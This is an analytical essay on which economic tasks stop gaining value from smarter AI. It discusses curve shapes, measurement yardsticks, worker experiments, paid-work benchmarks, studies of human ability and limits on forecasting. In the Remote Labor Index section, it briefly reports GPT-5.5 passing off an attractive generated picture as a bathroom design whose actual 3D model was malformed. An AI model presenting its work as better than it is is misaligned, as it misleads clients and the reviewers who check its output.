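# Which Economic Tasks Have Saturating Returns to Greater Machine Intelligence

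## What it means for returns to intelligence to saturate

Returns to intelligence are the extra value a task produces when the intelligence applied to it rises and everything else stays fixed. The term follows economists' use of returns to labour, land or capital. For some tasks these returns saturate, meaning that beyond a certain point further intelligence adds almost no value. Other tasks have open-ended returns, with no known ceiling over the range of intelligence under discussion. The idea has drawn attention since about 2024 because AI systems have improved quickly, and economists and AI developers disagree about how much of the economy will change as a result.

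Payroll calculation has saturating returns to intelligence. Suppose a firm's software gets ten payslips wrong in a year. Software that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets one wrong, saving the firm the cost of nine corrections. Another tenfold improvement saves the cost of only 0.9 corrections a year. However accurate the software becomes, the firm can't save more than the cost of the original ten mistakes.

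Now suppose the same firm bids for used equipment at auction. A better machine judges more accurately what each lot is worth and how high other bidders will go, so the firm wins more of the lots worth having and overpays for fewer. A machine ten times better could be worth a great deal, at least until rivals upgrade too, because the gain depends on the firm's lead over them. The value of the lots limits the total gain, but nobody can say in advance at what level of skill a bidder would have nothing left to gain.

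### Capability, copies, speed, cost and automation share

"Ten times better" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often confuse them. It can refer to capability, which is how well a system does a given task, measured in payroll by the number of wrong payslips. It can also mean that a firm runs more copies of the system, runs it faster, pays less for it, or raises the automation share, which is the fraction of tasks in a process that machines perform.

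Once every payslip is right, greater capability adds no value for the payroll office. Other improvements may still help. More copies can serve more firms, a faster payroll run lets staff correct their hours until the last afternoon, and a cheaper run saves money every month. The machine might also take over chasing missing timesheets, which a clerk still does by hand.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished intelligence from speed and number of copies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what advanced AI could do. He imagined a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Price can also change independently of intelligence. Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months,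 so even a task that gains nothing from a more intelligent machine can keep getting cheaper.

The economist Noah Smith used this separation in a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion. He was responding to the AI researcher François Chollet's conjecture that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Smith accepted that Chollet might be right about individual minds but still expected large gains in productivity. Companies can build more machines whenever they choose, which they can't do with people, and computers can take in more sensor data than any workforce could read. Smith's argument depends on copies, speed and data handling, so it would hold even if returns to capability had already run out.

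More copies of an AI system will not necessarily make up for capability it lacks. Standard models of research add researchers together in units of efficiency. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible. His own model separates what he calls "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from the output that each unit of computing yields on those tasks.

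Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that adding copies also has its own returns curve. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites tests in which adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning problems whose steps had to be done in order. In other work it cites, extra agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. Better coordination could change those numbers, and the paper leaves open whether AI teams will eventually become more productive per member as they grow.

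The gain from a more capable machine also depends on how much of the work it does. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In this model, the proportional gain from a slightly more able machine shrinks as the machine improves and grows with the share of tasks it performs. Improving a machine therefore stops being useful sooner if it does a tenth of the work than if it does nine-tenths.

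### Four shapes of the value curve

If we plot the value of the result against the intelligence applied to a task, the curve for payroll rises to a hard cap and stays there. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) proves a general version of this. It measures usefulness as the share of a set of tasks that a system can solve, and assumes that each larger system solves everything the smaller one did. Usefulness then never falls and never exceeds one, so the gains from successive enlargements must shrink towards zero. The proof is sound, but the cap exists because usefulness is defined as a share. If the last problems to be solved are worth far more than the early ones, as a new drug is worth more than another form letter, the value in money can climb steeply while the share solved levels off.

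A logarithmic curve never goes flat, but each equal gain in value requires multiplying the input by the same factor. Forecasting a chaotic system follows this pattern because small errors in measuring its current state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by one day. Cutting it a thousandfold adds about ten days, and cutting it a millionfold adds about twenty.

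On a linear curve, each step in skill adds the same amount. For example, a program that detects fraudulent insurance claims might recover another £1 million with each step until it had found all the fraud.

A convex curve gets steeper as it rises. If a job has ten steps and all of them must go right, a machine that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time finishes the whole job correctly about 11 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent success at each step, it finishes correctly about 35 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. Equal improvements in success at each step bring larger and larger improvements in the result, until the job always succeeds and the curve reaches a cap.

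Real curves can mix these shapes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that hands consecutive steps to AI and has a person check only the last one. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read the draft. Small improvements in the AI do little while the firm organises the work the same way. Once the AI is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile, the firm reorganises and the gain comes all at once. Demirer and his co-authors also found, in data on how workplaces use AI, that steps done by AI sit next to each other more often than chance would produce. This supports the idea of chains but doesn't measure the jumps. If the jumps are real, anyone who studies a firm between two of them could easily mistake a pause for saturation.

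### Why the shape depends on the yardstick

The horizontal axis of such a graph needs a unit, but intelligence has no natural one. Definitions of intelligence also vary. Amodei uses the word to mean a general ability to solve problems across many fields, while Imas, Koh and Legg use it to mean the ability to achieve goals. Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology in his model "has no natural units", so he works with ratios of growth rates.

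Altman's essay shows how much hangs on the choice. It describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and the value of steadily rising intelligence as "super-exponential". Take a milder case, in which each tenfold increase in computing buys one unit of intelligence and each unit doubles the value of the output. Against intelligence, value runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and the curve bends upwards. Against computing, the same figures show sharply diminishing returns, because a thousandfold outlay has bought an eightfold gain. Both graphs are correct. (Altman gave no measurements to support the stronger claim.)

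Changing the scale for intelligence in this way can make a logarithmic curve straight or convex, but it cannot remove a ceiling. If every payslip is already correct, greater intelligence cannot make the payslips more accurate, whichever scale is used. The claim that a task has a ceiling is therefore more robust than any claim about how sharply its curve bends.

Three measures are in common use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to understand, but it measures an input, and developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

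Benchmark indices combine the results of many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its zero and unit are conventions. On an early version, the frontier rose by about 0.6 units a year, while a later version puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Ability itself sped up by that much only if a point represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale, which nobody can check directly. Another popular measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of those lengths, which makes the trend roughly straight, whereas the same data curve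 steeply upwards when plotted in hours.

Test scores can also stop rising because of flaws in the test itself. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and then stalled. Understanding AI explained that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

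Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities across every word, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure across AI developers and published OpenAI's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

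That omission is large enough to change the ranking of models. The figures below come from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 beats o3 on one measure and loses to it on the other. Progress also speeds up at different times on the two measures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch's index accelerated during those years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the same perplexity scores have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.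 An economist who plotted the value of AI against perplexity would find value rising sharply through 2024 and 2025 while "intelligence" barely changed. For a single task, it is usually safer to measure ability in the task's own terms, such as wrong payslips per thousand.

### Marginal value, complements and who gains

The marginal value of something is the value that a little more of it would add. This can be tiny even when the total value is huge. A firm that couldn't run its payroll would soon lose its staff, but it would pay almost nothing for a more intelligent payroll system.

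The marginal value of an input often depends on what other inputs are available. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that neither can readily replace the other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Substitutes can replace each other, as gas and electricity can for heating a house. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure how easily one can replace the other with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

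The return to intelligence also depends on whose gain one counts. The private return goes to whoever uses the intelligence, while the social return also includes other people's gains and losses. For payroll the two are close, since a correct payslip harms nobody. When a better bidding machine wins equipment at auction, a rival bidder loses it, and the seller loses too if the price is lower. Society gains only to the extent that the equipment goes to someone who makes better use of it. The social return to a scientific discovery can exceed the private return, because people who paid nothing towards the discovery can use it.

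### Amodei's question about marginal returns

Amodei brought these ideas together in the 2024 essay, where he argued that people should get used to asking, "how much does being smarter help with this task ..." He rejected both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data or social factors already limit the rate of progress. He also offered what he called a guess at the factors that limit or complement intelligence.

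One limit on the returns to intelligence is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many ingenious theories. Some systems are also inherently too complex to predict, and Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving chaotically under each other's gravity. Human constraints include the law, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits; he thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, physical laws set limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a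 minimum amount of energy.

Amodei based the list on experience and argument, not measurements, and wrote it with scientific and social progress in mind. It fits everyday business less well. It omits the reason payroll saturates, which is that once the work is finished, the customer wants no more of it. It also omits rivals, who determine much of a better bidding machine's value.

Amodei expects the five limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of them. Researchers might develop laboratory methods that replace live animal experiments, build the larger particle accelerator that supplies the missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. Only the physical laws are fixed. Returns to intelligence on a task can therefore be saturated over two years but not over twenty, and Amodei regards the speed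 and order in which the limits give way as the main uncertainty. He applies the same reasoning to AI that helps build better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the smarter systems can do.

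## What workers gain from better models and from greater ability

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, so they can't show whether returns to capability have run out. Suppose a trial finds that clerks finish their reports 30 per cent faster with a chatbot. A weaker chatbot might have saved them just as much time, which would mean returns had run out before the trial began. But the same result could also occur if a weaker chatbot would have saved 10 per cent and a stronger one 60 per cent, which would mean returns are still rising steeply.

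The size of the gain doesn't show whether returns are saturating either. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, list trials in particular occupations that found gains of 15 to 56 per cent, along with surveys of whole workforces in which AI users saved only about 3 to 5 per cent of their time. They regard the small savings as consistent with saturation, but these could also mean that today's chatbots aren't yet good enough to do much of the work.

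Comparing trials from different years confuses the effect of the model with that of the job. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the Yale economist Ali Merali (2024) cites a 14 per cent gain among call-centre staff who used a model from about 2020, and a 40 per cent gain among professional writers who used the later ChatGPT. The newer model may have been more useful, or writing may suit AI better than answering calls. Merali has run two experiments that avoid this problem by giving different workers different models for the same tasks.

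### An experiment with 13 models

For the larger experiment, Merali (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific. Screening removed about 90 per cent of applicants, and nearly four-fifths of those who remained had at least three years' experience. Merali randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 language models or to a control group with no AI.

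The tasks resembled ordinary professional work and took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior colleague's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, and email feedback to the colleague. Experts with over five years in the field graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

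Across all the models, access to AI raised the average grade by 0.6 points. It also raised basic earnings per minute, which measure speed because payment per task is fixed. Merali puts that increase at 81 per cent, but this figure divides the gain by a regression constant that appears to describe one reference task, not the whole control group. Comparing the two groups' simple averages gives an increase of 50 per cent.

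To measure the effect of better models, Merali compared people's task times with the release dates of the models they used. Each year of progress was associated with an 8 per cent fall in task time, or about two minutes off a 25-minute task. But this calculation includes the people without AI and assigns them the date November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The trend therefore combines the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model at all. Even if all 13 models had saved the same amount of time, times would still appear to fall with each year of progress, because the slower control group has the earliest date. Merali extrapolates this trend to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 per cent in a decade.

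Comparing AI users only with each other avoids the problem. Among them, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3 per cent fall in time taken, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 16 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly improvement to compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms, but with an interval that wide, compute could account for all of the improvement or none of it.

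AI helped much more with analytical tasks, such as interpreting statistics, than with tasks that required other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Earnings including bonuses rose by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on the software tasks. Much of the gap may be because participants in the experiment had a text chatbot with little ability to operate other programs. AI agents can now do this, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would help.

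It is also unclear whether newer models improve tool-using work more slowly than analytical work. In Merali's main comparison, time fell by 10.7 per cent a year on analytical tasks and by 4.8 per cent on tool-using tasks. When the regression also accounts for participants' backgrounds and familiarity with AI, the falls are about 10.5 and 9.6 per cent. Both trends include the control group, so neither isolates the effect of a better model.

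### Why better models did not improve assisted work

For the analytical tasks, Merali also had the experts grade work that the models produced alone. Its quality rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used. They improved on the model's work when it would have earned about 3.5 alone, but handed in worse work than the model's when it would have earned 5 or 6.

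The comparison of compute and assisted quality includes 167 people, which is enough to rule out a rise as steep as the one for the models alone, but not a slower one. If every submission were halfway in quality between the worker's own work and the model's, grades would rise by about 0.26 points with each tenfold increase in compute, which is just inside the margin of error. Including the control group can be misleading, because it makes grades seem to improve by almost 0.4 points a year when they are plotted against release date with the control group at November 2022.

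Merali suggests that people can improve work that is only slightly better than their own, but make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. This would be a failure of verification. For example, a consultant who cannot tell a report that deserves a 6 from one that deserves a 4 may replace a correct but unfamiliar argument with a weaker one.

Alternatively, workers may have stopped trying once they thought they had earned the bonus. That might explain why they didn't aim for a 7, but not why they averaged less than the 5 they needed. Workers with one of the best models could have collected the full $30 with the least effort by pasting in its answer. Some may have been afraid to, because Merali refused to pay for grades of 0 or 1, which typically meant that someone had ignored the instructions or used a bot. Participants who knew this might have rewritten good text to make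 it look like their own, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

The chat interface may also have kept people from getting the models' best answers. A model gives a worse answer when someone pastes in half of the instructions, or asks for help with one paragraph, than when it receives the whole task. Participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so many of them probably did a good part of the work themselves. Merali's website monitored their use of the models, so one test would be to grade the answers that appeared on each person's screen. A grade of 6 would mean that the workers made good answers worse, while a grade of 4 would mean that the problem lay in how they used the chatbot.

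Merali's earlier experiment had a different result. In 2024, 300 professional translators each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They translated the first without AI, as a measure of their skill, and the rest either with one of 13 models or unaided.

| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | about 10 minutes | about 26 minutes |
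| Grade needed for a bonus | 6 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Effect of ten times more compute on time | 12.3% less | 6.3% less, but could be zero |
| Effect of ten times more compute on grade | 0.25 points higher | no measurable change (analytical tasks) |

The higher bonus threshold gave translators a reason to keep improving work that would already have earned a consultant the full payment. But translation is also easier to check. A translator can compare a sentence with the original in seconds, while a consultant checking a market report has to go back to the sources. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show whether the threshold or the ease of checking mattered more.

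In the translation study, slower workers gained more from better models. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the unaided task saved 21.1 per cent of their time with each tenfold increase in compute. The faster ones saved 4.9 per cent, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Returns to a better model may therefore run out sooner for a skilled user than for a less skilled one on the same task.

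Merali fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute in both experiments, which assumes that every tenfold increase in compute has the same effect. If the gains had stopped at, for example, the eighth-best model, the line would only have been less steep. To detect a plateau in speed, an experimenter would have to estimate the effect separately among the strongest models, which would take many more participants. The strongest model in the translation study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old.

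### What scores on paid work measure

Newer evidence comes from tests in which AI does paid work alone. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees a task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. In one update of the results, several models won or tied more than half of their comparisons, and the best won or tied about 74 per cent.

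A model that wins every comparison gets the maximum score on GDPval, even if much better work is possible. A legal memo slightly better than the professional's counts the same as one that saves the client a million pounds. A higher score means the model reaches a professional standard more often, which is valuable to an employer, but the score doesn't measure the value of exceeding that standard.

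The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a version without this ceiling. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* gives models Elo ratings, like those of chess players, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. The ratings can rise indefinitely, but they only reflect which work the judge prefers. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. A model could earn that lead by formatting its spreadsheets more neatly, even if no client would pay extra for that.

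The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring money. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, priced at $143,991 in total. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a record success rate of 15.8 per cent, up from a best of 2.5 per cent less than a year earlier.

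Each additional success on this test is a project that somebody paid for, so at current levels a higher score means more value. But the success rate counts a cheap logo the same as an expensive architectural design. The average project cost $633 and the median $200, so a model could complete the cheaper half of the projects and earn much less than half of the money. Scale Labs therefore also tracks the dollars each model earns. Neither measure rises further when a model's work is better than the freelancer's. The test also excludes physical work and projects that require contact with clients.

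The rise came from better working conditions as well as more capable models. The Center for AI Safety gave the models more help, including up to 24 hours for each project and tools to operate desktop software. It raised the budget from $30 to $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it judged the work acceptable or the money ran out. Older models could therefore have made some of the same improvement with the same help.

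The Center's attempt to automate the grading shows how hard such work is to check. Its AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover that the picture was fake, and a client who looked only at the picture would have paid for an unusable design.

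Epoch AI has tried a similar exercise on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against a list of requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's general capability index.

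A model that scores 65 per cent may deliver less than 65 per cent of an employee's value. Epoch cannot publish a chart with a wrong number until someone finds the error, even if the chart is attractive and on time. On such tasks the value curve is convex, and the last few points may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

APEX-Agents tests work that takes professionals in highly paid office jobs a couple of hours. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the instructions in APEX-Agents, like those in GDPval, are self-contained. Employees often have to work out what a client wants before they can start, so a model could get full marks on either test and still be unable to do the job. A higher score on either one shows only that a model does more of these prepared tasks well.

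Test designers also influence the answer through their choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields where its designers think the most advanced models are worth most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A higher score on GDPx therefore probably means more value, but only in fields that the designers chose because they expected high returns.

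Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and he recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult tasks. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the idea that two models can differ greatly in value on one task and hardly at all on another.

A model can also become more valuable in ways that its score doesn't measure, such as speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated time per task also fell, from about 75 minutes to 40.

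### Differences in ability among people

Researchers have studied the effects of differences in human ability for much longer than the effects of better models. In *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (1990), John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch pooled studies of individual workers' output. The standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of the average in routine jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity, and 48 per cent in professional and managerial jobs. Someone who outperforms 84 per cent of colleagues thus produces about a fifth more than average in a routine job and almost half more in a professional or managerial one.

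Effort and experience account for some of these differences. If the correlation between cognitive ability and output were 0.5 in every job, one standard deviation more ability would add roughly 10 per cent to output in routine work and 24 per cent in complex work. This fits the intuition that simple jobs offer less scope for intelligence. It doesn't show where output stops rising with ability in either kind of job, because a standard deviation is a single number and can't describe the curve's shape.

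Kording and Marinescu argue that returns to individual ability diminish, citing Swedish pay data. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) compared men's earnings with their scores on the cognitive tests that Sweden used for military conscription. Average ability rises with earnings over most of the range, then levels off and declines slightly among the top 3 per cent of earners.

However, greater ability could still raise pay even if ability levels off among top earners. Suppose high ability adds £20,000 to anyone's salary in a country where a few people, chosen by luck, earn £1 million. Those few will be no more able than anyone else, even though high ability still adds £20,000 to pay. Family connections or the choice of a well-paid profession could have the same effect as luck. Pay is also an imperfect guide to what people produce, particularly in markets where a few stars take most of the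 rewards.

Kording and Marinescu also mention the psychologist Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 140. The children did reasonably well, but not all of them were outstanding, and Terman's team had tested and rejected two others who later won Nobel Prizes. This is good evidence that a childhood IQ test cannot identify future Nobel laureates, but weaker evidence that returns to intelligence saturate, because the test may have measured the two rejected children badly and because exceptional success also requires luck and persistence.

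The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, suggests instead that extra ability still matters within the top 1 per cent. Its researchers gave a university entrance test to children of about 13 and followed those in the top 1 per cent into adulthood. Participants in the top quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents, and to publish more scientific work, than those in the bottom quarter. Some of the difference may come from the opportunities that high scores open up, such as places at better universities.

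The Swedish and American findings are compatible. Greater ability could keep improving a scientist's chance of a patent even if it had little to do with who becomes the highest-paid executive. Keuschnigg's team started with people's earnings and looked back at their ability, while the American researchers started with ability and looked at later achievement. The American approach is more relevant to returns to intelligence because it shows how achievement differs across levels of ability.

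### Why human differences are a poor guide to machines

Even a perfect study of human ability would cover only the range found in people, so it could not show how useful a machine with ability beyond that range would be. If lawyers' results improve steadily from the least able to the most able, the gains could still level off just beyond the best lawyer or continue far past that point.

Ability also affects which jobs people choose and whom employers hire. Able mathematicians tend to take jobs where mathematics pays, so their success doesn't show what the same ability would add in a warehouse. Existing jobs are also designed around people's abilities. Offices aren't organised for clerks who can read ten thousand contracts in a morning, so comparing clerks can't show how much a firm would gain by reorganising around a machine that can.

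Talented people's pay reflects their scarcity as well as their ability. A hospital can't copy its best diagnostician, but it can run many copies of a diagnostic program. The price of diagnostic skill might then fall sharply while patients benefit more than ever, so a human expert's salary is a poor estimate of what equal ability in a machine would be worth to patients.

Machine ability is also more uneven than human ability. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, so a single test score is informative about them. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that often performs like a human expert but falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. An employer would not expect these gaps in a person who was as strong in some areas.

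METR's task-length measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, where success rates stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A machine can therefore be far above the human range in one part of a job and below it in another, and the weaker part may determine whether the employer gets usable work.

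## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of a ceiling near human performance

If the best people already do a task about as well as it can be done, a machine far more capable than any human could do it only slightly better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

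Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where human slowness is a serious handicap, but they think few real tasks are like chess. They expect many others to have a high irreducible error, which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity [randomness] of the phenomenon". They believe people are already close to this limit in forecasting and persuasion.

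The prediction is about trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, so a machine that beats a lone amateur doesn't refute it. If the tools included the best AI, the prediction would be impossible to refute, because every improvement in AI would also count as an improvement in the people. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, makes this complaint about the essay's wider claim that AI is no more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

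### Chollet's bound and Smith's reply

François Chollet conjectures that intelligence is a ratio with an upper bound, which would explain why people might be near the limit at many tasks. Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion post, takes this to mean that intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, and that even an infinitely advanced model could extract no more than the data contain. Chollet concedes that individuals haven't reached the bound and that machines have faster processing and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools. If he's right, a team of forecasters with a search engine and a spreadsheet might do almost as well as any machine could.

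Smith replies that the world may follow "cloud laws", his term for patterns too diffuse and complex for one person to grasp or explain to another. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse, and language models now converse although nobody can write the rules down. If elections or recessions follow such laws, Chollet's team would miss them, because its members can only combine what each can understand and put into words.

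Smith doesn't identify any such law in politics, so this is speculation. But it does show a weakness in the argument from irreducible error, because a pattern nobody can see looks the same as chance. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes. Human methods levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, but that wasn't the limit, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold later reached about 90 per cent.

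### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that p is the best estimate anyone could make from the available information, and that a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

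(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster's expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the true probability. Skill can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. If p is 70 per cent, the second term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, and one who says 65 per cent has 0.2125. Halving the mistake removes three-quarters of the avoidable error but improves the score by only 0.0075, so forecasters of quite different skill can have almost the same score once they are near the limit.

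A forecaster's record can't show where the limit on accuracy is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster might have known that half of the events had a 90 per cent chance and the other half a 50 per cent chance, and would have scored about 0.17. If both had the same information, some of the 0.21 was avoidable all along, but if the better forecaster had found more information, the irreducible error itself fell.

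### Chaos and the weather

Chaos limits forecasts even when nothing is random. If errors double at a steady rate, better measurements can always extend the forecast a little, but the weather appears to have a firmer limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small features of the atmosphere than in large ones, so finer measurements add less and less time. Suppose that measuring features 1,000 kilometres across gave eight days' warning, the next level of detail added four days, and each further level added half as much as the one before. The total would approach 16 days but never exceed it.

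Meteorologists usually put the real limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that measuring the atmosphere's current state ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements couldn't get past this limit, but could still predict averages beyond it, such as London being warmer in July than in January.

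Political questions probably vary in the same way. A scandal in the last week can decide a close election, but a party 30 points ahead will almost certainly win. Physicists can estimate the limit of weather prediction because they know the equations that govern the atmosphere. Nobody has such equations for politics, so the limit there is unknown.

### What a perfect forecast is worth

The decision a forecast informs also limits how much the forecast can be worth. Suppose a firm can start a project that will either earn 100 or lose 80, with even odds. Without a forecast, going ahead earns 10 on average (half of 100 minus half of 80). With perfect foresight, the firm would go ahead only when the project would succeed, and would earn 50 on average. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 40 to this firm, and no forecaster, however intelligent, could be worth more.

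Most forecasters are worth less. The table assumes that the forecaster is equally good at spotting successes and failures, and that the firm ignores forecasts too weak to rely on.

| How often the forecaster is right | Firm's average result | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 14 | 4 |
| 80% | 32 | 22 |
| 90% | 41 | 31 |
| 100% | 50 | 40 |

A forecaster who is right less than about 56 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the firm should go ahead even after a warning. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.9. If chance limited accuracy to 80 per cent, a forecaster could add at most 22.

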